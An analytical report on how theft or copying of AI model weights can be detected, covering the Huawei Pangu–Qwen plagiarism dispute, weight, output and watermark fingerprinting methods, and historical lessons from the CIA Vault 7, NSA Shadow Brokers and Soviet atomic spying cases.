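Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model has 72 billion weights in a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the network process each word. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had built the model by enlarging Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, and training it further, a method engineers call upcycling.

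The accusation mattered beyond the two companies because Huawei presented Pangu as evidence of what its Ascend chips can do. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that China was looking for alternatives to Nvidia as American export controls tightened. If Alibaba had already done much of the training, Pangu would be weaker evidence of the chips' abilities.

The accusers compared one simple statistic. A language model consists of layers, and each layer contains four attention matrices, which are tables of weights that help determine how the model relates words to one another. For each matrix in each layer, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers are spread. That gave them four curves per model, each running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled every curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation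 of 1, so that only its shape counted. For two models with L layers each, whose rescaled curves have the values aₗ and bₗ at layer l, the similarity is the correlation

r = (1/L) × Σ aₗbₗ

which is 1 if the curves have the same shape and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Pangu and Qwen scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 on the four matrices, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models in the comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

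Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code under the licence terms and had labelled it. That is a fair answer on that point, since a developer can reuse code without copying weights. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July, when zhangxinyue's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (2025) appeared.

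### How good was the evidence?

The accusers gave readers reasons to doubt them. The paper lists six authors, but zhangxinyue describes the source as one unnamed person who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The GitHub page soon disappeared. The paper also gives Pangu's training length as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. None of this affects the correlation, which anyone could recalculate from the published weights.

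Commenters on Chinese forums objected that standard deviations are too crude to establish copying. A standard deviation reduces a matrix with millions of entries to one number, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the curves partly reflect a model's architecture. Huawei had reused some of Qwen's code, so the two models could have similar designs even if Huawei had not copied the model. But Alibaba's own Qwen models, which have much in common, scored only 0.4 to 0.9 against each other, so a similar design would probably not be enough to produce a score of 0.927.

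The best technical objection came in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which tested the accusers' method on small models of known origin. Two unrelated models, started from different random numbers, scored 0.950, while a model and its descendant, trained further on computer code, scored 0.489. The method would therefore have identified an unrelated model as a copy and missed the actual descendant. However, the models had only twelve layers, so each correlation was calculated from only twelve points, and Yoon and colleagues had warned that their method might fail on models with fewer than a billion weights. When Li and colleagues applied it to descendants of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, several scored a perfect 1.0000.

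The accusers' method also did well on LeaFBench, a public collection of 149 models with known ancestry. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that the method identified 99.2% of related models at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. They were promoting a rival method, so they had no reason to overstate this one's accuracy. Even so, they listed Pangu among "models of unclear origin" in a February 2026 version of the paper.

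The correlation is strong evidence and needs an explanation, but the press reports of Huawei's statement don't include one. It isn't proof, because the accusers checked their method against only one known case of upcycling. In July 2026, Bin Adil and Aamir complained in *modelDNA* that no neutral party had been able to rerun the numbers. The weights were public, but there was no body that both sides trusted, with a method and a threshold agreed in advance.

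### Comparing weights

Weight comparison works because training starts from random numbers and never completely erases them. Zhang and Goldstein demonstrated this with four small models, trained from two random starting points on two sets of text. Their test matched models that shared a starting point, even when their training text differed, and found no match between models that shared only the text. So two companies that train on the same web pages will not end up with matching weights by accident.

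The method needs both sets of weights but doesn't need to run either model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes.

Error rates vary widely between methods. Of the five that Zhang and Goldstein compared on LeaFBench, the weakest caught 37% of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their own caught all of them. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool identified the right parent for all 13 models tested and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated ones. Both samples are small. Even if all the comparisons were independent, a tool that wrongly flags 2.8% of unrelated models would have a 5% chance of making no errors in 107 comparisons. By the same calculation for the 13 related models, the true rate of missed copies could be as high as 21%.

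Two other papers report clean separations on similarly small samples. *SELF* (2025) measures a distance between models, which stayed below 21 for related models and above 34 for ten unrelated ones. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's family from its internal pattern when it refuses a request, and was correct for all 76 modified models tested. The method had to assign every model to one of six families, so the test doesn't measure how often it would assign a parent to a model that has none.

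Further training usually weakens the match without removing it. In *SELF*, the derived model furthest from its parent, at a distance of 20.98, was a Qwen model that Alibaba had trained to write code. Zhang and Goldstein report very strong matches even after trillions of additional tokens. When they added noise to the weights, the models became useless long before the match disappeared. Changes to a model's structure can make its ancestry harder to detect than further training does. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool returned "no match" for one restructured model whose ancestry is public, although Zhang and Goldstein's method traced it correctly.

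A match shows only that two models share an ancestor. It doesn't show which came first, or whether both descend from a third, so investigators still need release dates and other records. Distillation leaves no trace in the weights. DeepSeek made some of its small models by training Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of R1, and *SELF* places one of them very close to its Qwen parent, at a distance of 3.4. A weight test can therefore trace that model to Qwen but not to R1, even though it learned to reason from R1's outputs. For the same reason, a weight test could neither confirm nor refute the distillation charges that American companies made in 2026.

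### Comparing outputs

If a suspect model's weights are secret but it answers questions, investigators can compare its answers with those of the original. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does this using single-token answers. A model asked the same thing many times will give some answers more often than others, and these frequencies form its fingerprint.

An investigator needs permission to query a model repeatedly; the method in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) takes 200 queries. That paper also notes that some tests require the original model's weights, which its owner has but an outside investigator may not.

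*One Token Is Enough* reports an equal error rate of 7.3%, which means that at one threshold the test wrongly matches 7.3% of different models and misses 7.3% of true matches. If one suspect in ten were a copy, a match on this test would raise the probability of copying from 10% to 59%. A match on a weight test that performed as well as the accusers' method did on LeaFBench would raise it to 92%. The gap is probably wider in practice, because the 7.3% comes from recognising the same model twice, which is easier than recognising a modified descendant.

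Further training makes comparing models' answers less reliable, and it affects this method more than it affects comparing weights. Nvidia publicly said it had built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but after heavy further training the model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

Resemblance can also have several causes. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions. A distilled model may also resemble its teacher, so an output test can't reliably show whether a company copied answers or a state copied files. The best evidence of this kind is a shared ability so unusual that it is unlikely to arise twice independently. In 2024, the developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 knew their model was unusually good at reading rare ancient Chinese inscriptions, so they were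 able to test Llama3-V, a supposedly new model, and show that it had the same skill.

### Marks planted by the owner

An owner can also create such an oddity deliberately by training the model to give a secret response to a secret question. It can later ask a suspect model the same question. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two earlier versions of this method. One uses eight questions with a random string as the answer, and counts a single correct response as a match. The other trains the model to give 1,024 slightly unusual answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany. The paper's own method puts a statistical pattern into the model's answers on a chosen subject.

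The owner can check for the mark just by questioning the suspect model, but must have planted it before the theft. False alarms can be extremely rare. A model that answered with random letters would produce a particular eight-letter string about once in 200 billion tries. Missed copies are the bigger problem. Yoon and colleagues argue that even brief further training can erase a watermark, although they too were promoting a rival method. The 2025 watermark paper reports that its mark survives changes that disrupt the two earlier ones, based on five detection attempts for each method and setting. Five attempts can expose a fragile mark but are too few to show that misses are rare, because a mark that works only 55% of the time would still pass all five in about one of every 20 such tests.

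### A model that outsiders cannot reach

All three methods fail against a model that a state runs only in secret. Comparing weights requires the suspect model's files, and the other two methods require putting questions to the model. A ministry that runs stolen weights on a closed network will allow neither. A spy might bring out some of the model's output, but investigators need answers to questions they choose, and they often need to ask them many times.

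Inspections wouldn't solve this, because a test clears only the files that Beijing hands over. An intelligence service could compare the secret model's weights with the original's very accurately, but only if it first stole a copy of the secret model.

Chinese companies' published models are much easier to check. An American company can download each new one and compare it with the weights of all its own models, including those it never released. A match would be a serious discovery, but outsiders could verify it only if the company gave them access to its weights, which are its most valuable secret, and a Chinese denial would sound much like Huawei's. Finding no match would be good evidence that the published model wasn't copied from that company, but almost no evidence about what the state holds elsewhere.

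### What the victim can look for at home

The victim can also search its own systems for signs of theft. The most basic evidence is its logs of who opened which files, from which machine, and how much data left the network. Logs help only if the company recorded the right events, kept the records and has someone who reads them. When an employee's job includes opening the weights, that access looks the same in a log whether or not the employee is honest.

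Limits on outgoing data make theft slower and easier to detect. Bin Adil and Aamir's example of 15 gigabytes for 7 billion weights is about two bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would fill about 2 terabytes. If a company lets no more than 20 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the model, stealing a full copy would take about 100 days. The model's normal answers are text and take up little space, so a tight limit need not disturb customers.

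Insider investigations compare what employees opened with what their work required and follow up the differences. These investigations are slow and can strain relations in a laboratory where many people need access to the same files. Gekker and colleagues include staff vetting for sensitive AI work among their priorities, and the experts they consulted ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance. Sharing matters because one company may dismiss a strange login that another would recognise, and a government may learn of a theft by spying on the thief.

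Some intruders stay hidden for more than a year. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, describes the SolarWinds operation of 2019. Hackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence gained hidden access to 18,000 organisations through one software supplier and chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security company FireEye. They went undetected for about 14 months. The case is old and extreme, so it is weak evidence about the typical intrusion today. But averages understate how long intruders stay hidden, because they include only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

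Fourteen months is longer than any published estimate of China's lag. A thief with that much time could use a stolen model until ordinary Chinese models had caught up with it, and by the time the victim learned of the theft, it would hardly matter. Discovering a break-in also doesn't establish what the intruders took. Nevo says the public still doesn't fully know what the SolarWinds intruders copied. An AI company that finds an old break-in may not know what was copied either, and its government would then only suspect a theft.

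### What a clean search proves

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has stolen a company's weights. Investigators search the company's systems, with a 60% chance of catching a real theft, and find nothing. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that a search never raises a false alarm.

Imagine 1,000 companies in this position. Thieves have robbed 200 of them, and the searches expose 120 of those thefts. That leaves 880 companies with a clean result, of which 80 have lost their weights, or about 9%. In general, if p is the probability of theft before the search and d is the chance of catching a real one, the probability of theft after a clean search is

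p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

To bring this below a target t, the chance of catching a theft has to exceed

(p − t) / (p(1 − t))

With p at 20% and t at 5%, the cut-off that the planner used earlier, d must exceed about 79%.

| Chance of catching a real theft | Theft probability left, starting from 10% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 13.0% | 37.5% |
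| 60% | 4.3% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Needed to get below 5% | 53% | 79% | 95% |

Two officials can therefore read the same clean report and reach different conclusions. One who initially put the probability of theft at 10% now puts it below the cut-off, while one who started at 50% still puts it above 25%.

The 60% is the hardest number to establish. A company could hire testers to stage thefts and count how many its staff notice. If they notice 12 out of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but the true figure could reasonably be between 39% and 78%, which puts the remaining probability of theft between 5% and 13%. Hired testers are also likely to be less capable than a large intelligence service, so the real chance of catching a theft is probably lower than in the tests.

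A second search helps only if it covers different evidence. Two independent searches, each with a 60% chance of detecting a theft, would together catch 84% of thefts. If both found nothing, the probability of theft would be 3.8%, down from about 9% after the first search. If the second team reads the same logs as the first, it will probably miss the same thefts, and the probability will stay near 9%.

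Real searches raise false alarms, because employees copy large files for good reasons and logs contain errors. Suppose that when no theft has occurred, one search in ten reports one anyway. A clean result then leaves the probability of theft at 10% instead of 9%, which hardly matters. But an alarm raises it only to 60%, so a government that acted on every alarm would be wrong two times in five.

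## The stolen NSA and CIA hacking tools

The NSA and the CIA have both lost hacking tools that they badly wanted to keep secret, and the public record of those losses is unusually full. A hacking tool is a program that uses a flaw in other software to get into a computer. Like model weights, these tools are files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. They are most valuable while the maker of the flawed software doesn't know about the flaw. Once the maker finds out, it can issue a patch that corrects the flaw, and the tool stops working on every computer with the patch installed.

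### The CIA's lost archive

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had the hacking tools of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). By November it had published material from them in 26 instalments, mostly under the name Vault 7.

The thief was Joshua Schulte, a software developer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes the theft. In April 2016 the CIA caught him giving himself administrator rights to a project he no longer worked on. It warned him and removed administrator rights from all the developers, but Schulte had secretly left one administrator session open. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to break into the backups and copy the centre's development archives. He then restored the network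 to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

The CIA's own inquiry, *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), is the most useful document on the case. It became public in redacted form in 2020, when *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, explained that prosecutors had used the excerpts as evidence in court. The task force estimated that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The agency did not monitor what users did on the development network, staff shared administrator passwords, and nothing effective stopped anyone from copying files to a portable drive.

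An AI company with records this poor could not tell whether its best model had been stolen. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. The CIA's lower estimate of how much data it lost is less than a tenth of that, and its upper estimate is enough for 17 complete copies.

The task force wrote that the CIA did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks made its announcement more than ten months later. It added that if a hostile state had taken the data without publishing it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same of the vast majority of data on the agency's operational systems.

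Reuters' *U.S. Intel and Law Enforcement Agencies Were Aware of CIA Breach* (2017) gives an earlier date, citing anonymous officials who said the day after the announcement that they had known of a breach since the end of 2016. The task force's account is probably more reliable, because the task force had better access and its account embarrassed its own agency. Different parts of the government may also have known different things. Even by the officials' account, the theft went unnoticed for about eight months.

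To work out what had been stolen, the task force studied what WikiLeaks had published. The documents came from two parts of the network, a store of source code and a collaboration site, and the task force concluded that WikiLeaks had everything in both. It also judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which contained the finished versions of all the tools. The folder was better protected, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to steal. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when the folder held newer ones that were easier to use.

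That last argument works only if the thief publishes. If a state had stolen the files and kept them secret, the task force would have had no published documents to trace and could not have drawn conclusions from which versions the thief chose to publish. It would have had to base its estimate on what investigators could reconstruct from a network without proper logs. Even with all the published material, the task force described its findings on the size and date of the loss as "educated assumptions". Fortune (2024) reported that, seven years later, the judge who sentenced Schulte said the full extent of the damage would probably never be known.

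### What the NSA knew about the Shadow Brokers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and computers, learned that it had lost hacking tools when a group advertised them. On 13 August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of the tools on Twitter and posted a free sample. In January 2017 it published a list of further files. On 14 April 2017 it released a large collection for anyone to download, including powerful tools for attacking Microsoft Windows.

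The NSA already knew that some of this material was at risk. According to Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016), NSA officials told investigators that someone working for the agency had left tools on a remote computer about three years earlier and had admitted it soon afterwards. The tools attacked equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. The NSA didn't warn the companies, but adjusted its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools, particularly Chinese and Russian hackers.

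If a rival had picked up the tools and thought nobody knew, the NSA could have watched quietly to learn which targets the rival was attacking and how it worked, while continuing to use the tools itself. The sensors detected no foreign use against American or allied targets, and the agency took this as a reason not to warn the manufacturers. But such sensors can't detect a copy that a rival is studying, saving for a war or using where the NSA isn't looking. The manufacturers' customers remained exposed until the Shadow Brokers published the tools and the companies issued patches.

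The careless operator may not have been the source of everything. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a New York Times investigation from November 2017, reports that the Shadow Brokers also had slide presentations and other files that no hacker would have needed on a remote machine. There were other possible sources. One NSA developer had taken tools home, where Russian hackers copied them from his computer. A contractor, Harold Martin, had filled his house, car and garden shed with secret material that included much of what the group had. After 15 months, investigators still didn't know whether they were looking for a hacker, an insider or both. American officials strongly believed that Russia was behind the group.

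The NSA also tried to estimate the extent of the loss. None of the leaked files was newer than 2013, which relieved the officials assessing the damage and was some evidence that the thief had lost access by then. But the officials could date only the files that the group chose to release, and a state with newer tools would have had good reason to keep them for its own use. A former employee of the hacking unit said the agency didn't know how to stop the leak "or even what 'it' is".

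### Chinese groups had some of the tools first

Others had been using NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers appeared. *Buckeye*, published by the American security company Symantec in May 2019, describes how the hacking group of that name attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of an NSA tool on 31 March 2016, and a Belgian educational institution an hour later. This was four and a half months before the first Shadow Brokers post and more than a year before the large release. Symantec doesn't link the group to a country, but *Chinese spies used NSA hacking tools to attack PH, other US allies* (Perlroth, Sanger and Shane, 2019) identifies it as a contractor of China's Ministry of State Security.

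Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got the tools, but thought the group had most likely recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tools from the recording. Buckeye never used the larger NSA program that managed the tools, which suggests that it had only a few pieces. If Symantec is right, nobody broke into the NSA, and searching the agency's own logs would not have revealed the loss. Buchanan (2019), in *Why Are the U.S.'s Cyber Secrets Getting Stolen?*, argues that the case may not involve any serious American mistake. A state that uses its tools against skilled opponents has to expect some of them to notice and learn from the attack, and Buchanan points out that the NSA learns from foreign hackers in the same way.

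Two years later, *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen 2021), from the Israeli company Check Point, reported an older and clearer case. It showed that a tool used by the Chinese group APT31 was a copy of one that the NSA had had since at least 2013. The earliest date inside the copy is 27 October 2014. The copy contained instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw that the tool exploited. The NSA's original had the same useless instructions because it shared code with a related tool that did work on Windows 2000. A developer writing the tool from scratch would have had no reason to include them, so their presence in both versions shows that the two are related and that the NSA's came first.

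Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had the NSA's actual files. The group could have captured them during an American operation against a Chinese target or on a third party's network that it was also watching, or taken them from the NSA's own infrastructure. Having the files resembles stealing a model's weights, whereas Buckeye, which probably reconstructed a tool by observing what it did, used a method closer to distillation.

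| Tools | In other hands by | Loss became known | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA development archives | April 2016 | March 2017 | over 10 months |
| NSA tools against network equipment | about 2013 | August 2016 | about 3 years |
| NSA tools used by Buckeye | March 2016 | May 2019 | about 3 years |
| NSA tool copied by APT31 | October 2014 | February 2021 | over 6 years |

The dates for the two Chinese cases are when the public found out. The NSA may have known earlier, but it did not comment on Symantec's findings. For the network tools, the first date is when they were exposed to theft, and they may have been stolen later. All four intervals are longer than the four-to-eight-month lag that American government testers estimated for Chinese AI models in 2026. The intervals cover only losses that came to light.

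Chance played a large part in the discoveries. The American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin detected APT31's tool and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw it exploited in March 2017 and attributed the tool to the Chinese group. The NSA's original was online within weeks. Anyone could have compared the two, but almost four years passed before anybody published the connection. Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News he was surprised that Buckeye's tools had been in use for two years "without anyone noticing".

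Buckeye seems not to have used the tools against the United States, and Perlroth and colleagues report two possible explanations from Symantec's researchers. The group may have assumed that the Americans had defences against their own tools, or it may not have wanted to reveal that it had them. If the second explanation is right, a victim that monitors its own networks for a stolen tool is looking where a careful thief is least likely to use it. APT31 was apparently less careful, since Lockheed Martin's report suggests that it attacked an American target.

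### After publication

The threat of publication gave the NSA a reason to disclose a Windows flaw it had kept secret. Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* says the agency alerted Microsoft when it realised that the Shadow Brokers had its best Windows tool. Schneier believes the warning "prevented a true disaster". Microsoft issued the patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the group released the tool. The CIA was less prepared, because its hacking centre had no plans to limit the damage if its tools got out.

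Microsoft's March patch also hindered Buckeye, whose theft was not yet publicly known, by fixing one of the two flaws its tool relied on. Attackers still used the tool until at least September 2018, presumably against computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

Many computers were still unpatched on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the release of the stolen NSA tools, when the WannaCry attack began to lock people out of their files and demand payment. Fortune (2017) reported that it affected at least 150 countries. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) acknowledged that hospitals, businesses and governments had not installed a patch released two months earlier. Microsoft blamed the NSA for hoarding flaws and compared the loss of the tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American armed forces. The comparison conveys the danger,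 but the loss of the tools was harder to detect than a theft of missiles would be.

NotPetya followed in June and destroyed data on computers around the world. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and cites an estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Perlroth and colleagues attribute the attacks that used the published NSA tools to North Korean and Russian hackers. According to Buchanan, attacks that the Shadow Brokers' leaks helped to enable caused more than $10 billion in damage.

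The publication also harmed the NSA. Two former employees told Perlroth and colleagues that the agency had to disclose its stock of software flaws to Microsoft and shut down some of its most sensitive counterterrorism operations. The New York Times investigation found that the NSA was still replacing much of its arsenal in late 2017 and was starting fewer operations. The Justice Department said Schulte's theft cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars.

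### Publication is not the same as open possession

WannaCry and NotPetya happened because everybody had the stolen tools, so they don't show that a theft is more dangerous once everybody knows about it. When stolen files are published, the victim learns of the theft, but every government and criminal who wants the files also gets them. In open possession, both sides know that one rival has the files, but nobody else can use them.

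These cases came closest to open possession in early 2017. On 8 January the Shadow Brokers published a list of file names that made it clear they had the NSA's Windows tools, but they didn't release the tools until 14 April. During those 96 days, the NSA knew that the group had the tools, the group knew that the NSA knew, and the public had only the list. Microsoft fixed the most important flaws that the tools exploited in the same period. The example is imperfect because the NSA could only presume that it was dealing with Russia, and Chinese hackers secretly had some of the tools as well.

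A rival can benefit from showing that it has stolen tools. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked many of its secrets in 2013, discussed the first Shadow Brokers post in messages reproduced by Common Dreams (2016). He wrote that rivals had broken into the NSA's attack servers before, but that "publicly demonstrating" it was new. American officials were then deciding whether to blame Russia openly for hacking the Democratic Party. Snowden suspected the post was a warning that whoever had the files could prove American responsibility for attacks launched from the same server, perhaps including attacks on allies. This was conjecture, but the logic is sound. A rival can threaten to reveal or use only what it has held back, so each release weakens the threat.

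A state that steals frontier weights has little reason to publish them, because publication would give the model to all its other rivals and end its advantage. If Beijing stole an American model and Washington could prove it, one capable state would openly possess the model. Planners can learn very little about that case from the $10 billion of damage caused by the NSA tools. If a leaker like Schulte put the weights on the internet, the result would be much closer to the Shadow Brokers' release.

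### Stolen weights cannot be patched

Patches gave the NSA a remedy for the theft of its hacking tools that an AI company would lack if its model weights were stolen. A hacking tool works only on other people's computers, and their owners can defeat it with a patch even if they never find the thief. Using the tool also puts it on machines where a company such as Lockheed Martin may find it. Stolen weights run on the thief's own computers, where no patch can reach them and outsiders are unlikely to see them.

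The victim could still limit some uses of a stolen model by running its own copy to search important software for flaws, then fixing them before the thief could find them with the stolen copy. That would protect the programs the victim had checked, but the stolen model would be just as good at finding flaws in other software.

Weights lose their value in a different way, as better models appear. If a rival's own models are consistently eight months behind, they will match a copy stolen today in about eight months, and the copy will then give the rival nothing it could not have built itself. Discovering the theft can't shorten that period and may lengthen it, because the usual responses, such as tighter chip controls and the closing of fake accounts, slow the development of the rival's own models. If those responses increased the lag to 12 months, the stolen copy would stay ahead of the rival's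 own models for a year.

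## Soviet atomic spying and the American estimates of 1949–1950

Nobody outside government knows how the loss of the NSA's tools changed American estimates of Russia and China. The effect of Soviet atomic spying is easier to trace, because American officials estimated Soviet progress both before and after they learned of the spying, and many of their papers are now public. Before they knew, they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. Afterwards, some of them thought the Soviet Union might already be ahead on the hydrogen bomb, when it was years behind.

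### The forecast of 1948

In July 1948 the director of the CIA sent President Truman a short forecast, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter, 1948). It gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed, as did the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of making American nuclear weapons.

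Hillenkoetter admitted that he could not determine how far the Soviet project had got, so he had to estimate its progress from the experience of the Americans, British and Canadians. That method works if a rival has to do the same work, but a rival that steals can skip some of it. He also had a recent report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed in the summer of 1947 by the lack of progress. The report may well have been true, but it made a late date for the first Soviet bomb seem more reliable than it was.

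Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, gave the Soviet Union the design secrets of the American bomb. He worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1944 to 1946 as a member of the British delegation.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 13 months after the forecast. American scientists found the explosion's products in air samples, and Truman announced the test on 23 September, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* recounts.

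The hidden theft explains only part of this error. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, estimate that Fuchs saved the Soviet project perhaps one or two years. Without him, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. The analysts' most probable date would still have been two to three years too late, because they had also underrated Soviet scientists and industry. But the test would not have come before their earliest date. Worst-case planners rely on that earliest date, and it was wrong because of a theft they didn't know about.

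Hillenkoetter also estimated that the Soviet Union would have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, and at most 50 if it came in 1950. Both figures imply about ten bombs a year. At that rate, a first bomb in August 1949 raised the maximum to about 60. The test was a shock, but by the CIA's reasoning it called for a fairly small correction to the estimated number of bombs.

### Fears that came before the confession

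A few officials knew about Fuchs by the time of the test. The FBI and British intelligence identified him in August 1949, with help from Soviet messages of 1944 that American code-breakers had partly read, according to AFSA (1950), the agency that preceded the NSA. The AEC's commissioners heard of his treason only after Truman's first decision on the hydrogen bomb.

The hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the "Super", would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms. It was expected to be up to a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb, which splits heavy ones. American officials were already worried that the Soviet Union would build it. The AEC told Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) that the Russians knew the ideas and could probably build such a bomb in about the time the Americans would need. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *The United States Military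 Position* (23 November 1949), called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote Truman a long letter arguing against those who opposed an all-out effort to build it.

On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. His letter to the AEC, summarised in *Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023), directed it to assess whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the AEC and the Department of Defense. On the same day he ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability". The phrase appears at the start of *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategy paper that resulted. Officials still described a Soviet thermonuclear,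 or hydrogen, bomb as only possible.

Fuchs signed his confession four days before this decision, and Truman had heard of his admission by then, according to Oxford University Press. The news may have strengthened Truman's resolve, but it can't have been the main reason for the January order, because his advisers had argued for a hydrogen bomb in 1949, when few of them knew about Fuchs.

### General Loper's memorandum

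The confession had a clearer effect in February. Robert LeBaron, the Secretary of Defense's deputy for atomic energy, asked Generals Herbert Loper and Kenneth Nichols to work out what the treason meant, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history.

In his memorandum, Loper estimated maximum Soviet capabilities from what Fuchs had known and could have passed on. According to Hewlett and Duncan, that information could have strengthened the Soviets significantly. Loper suggested that the Soviet Union might be level with the United States on the hydrogen bomb, or even ahead.

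A thief can catch up with its victim by stealing, but it can get ahead only by making progress of its own. Loper had some reason to think the Soviets had made such progress. In April 1946 Fuchs had attended a secret conference at Los Alamos that reviewed the latest designs for the Super, so Moscow could have had the American ideas by that summer. The Americans had then let the work lag. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed hardest for the weapon, told McMahon's committee in March 1950 that too many scientists, including himself, had left Los Alamos after the war. If the Soviets had started with the same ideas in 1946 and worked harder on them for almost four years, they could have been ahead.

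However, a Soviet lead required four things. Fuchs had to have passed on the ideas in full, and they had to be sound. Soviet leaders had to have put physicists on the Super while they were still struggling to build an atomic bomb. The plants that made its fuel had to have escaped American notice. If, to use invented numbers, each condition had an even chance and none depended on the others, the probability of all four would be about 6%. The planner described earlier, who prepares for anything with at least a 5% chance, would still have to prepare for a Soviet lead that he considered very unlikely.

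Loper's answer was therefore defensible as long as everyone remembered it was a maximum. LeBaron told Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, that the Soviets might be much closer to the Americans than anyone had believed, which Hewlett and Duncan call an "alarming thought". The memorandum suited an argument LeBaron was already making. He had been pressing the AEC for more urgency since the beginning of February, and had passed on complaints that its programme lacked energy.

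LeBaron also heard good evidence against one of the four conditions. On 23 February he and his committee visited Los Alamos, where the director, Norris Bradbury, told them that an atomic bomb didn't reach the temperature of about 400 million degrees needed to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The laboratory hoped to ignite the deuterium by adding tritium, a heavier and much scarcer form that reacts at a lower temperature. Bradbury thought that the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb in 1940 had been surer of success than his own staff were now. Los Alamos still had no solution four years after Fuchs left, so he could not have given one to Moscow.

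### What Truman added in March

On 24 February Johnson asked Truman for an "all-out program" to build the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs supported him, and he had already sent the generals' appraisal to the White House. Truman passed the request to a National Security Council committee with representatives from the State Department, the Department of Defense and the AEC.

When the committee's staff met on 1 March, Henry Smyth, a physicist and AEC commissioner, said he knew of no recent intelligence that justified reconsidering the size of the programme. This was fair, even though Fuchs had confessed a month earlier. His confession was new evidence of what the Soviets had been told, but it contained nothing about what they had built, and nobody had seen a new Soviet plant or detected another test. Smyth added that neither the AEC's staff nor LeBaron's committee had yet suggested a way to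 speed up the work.

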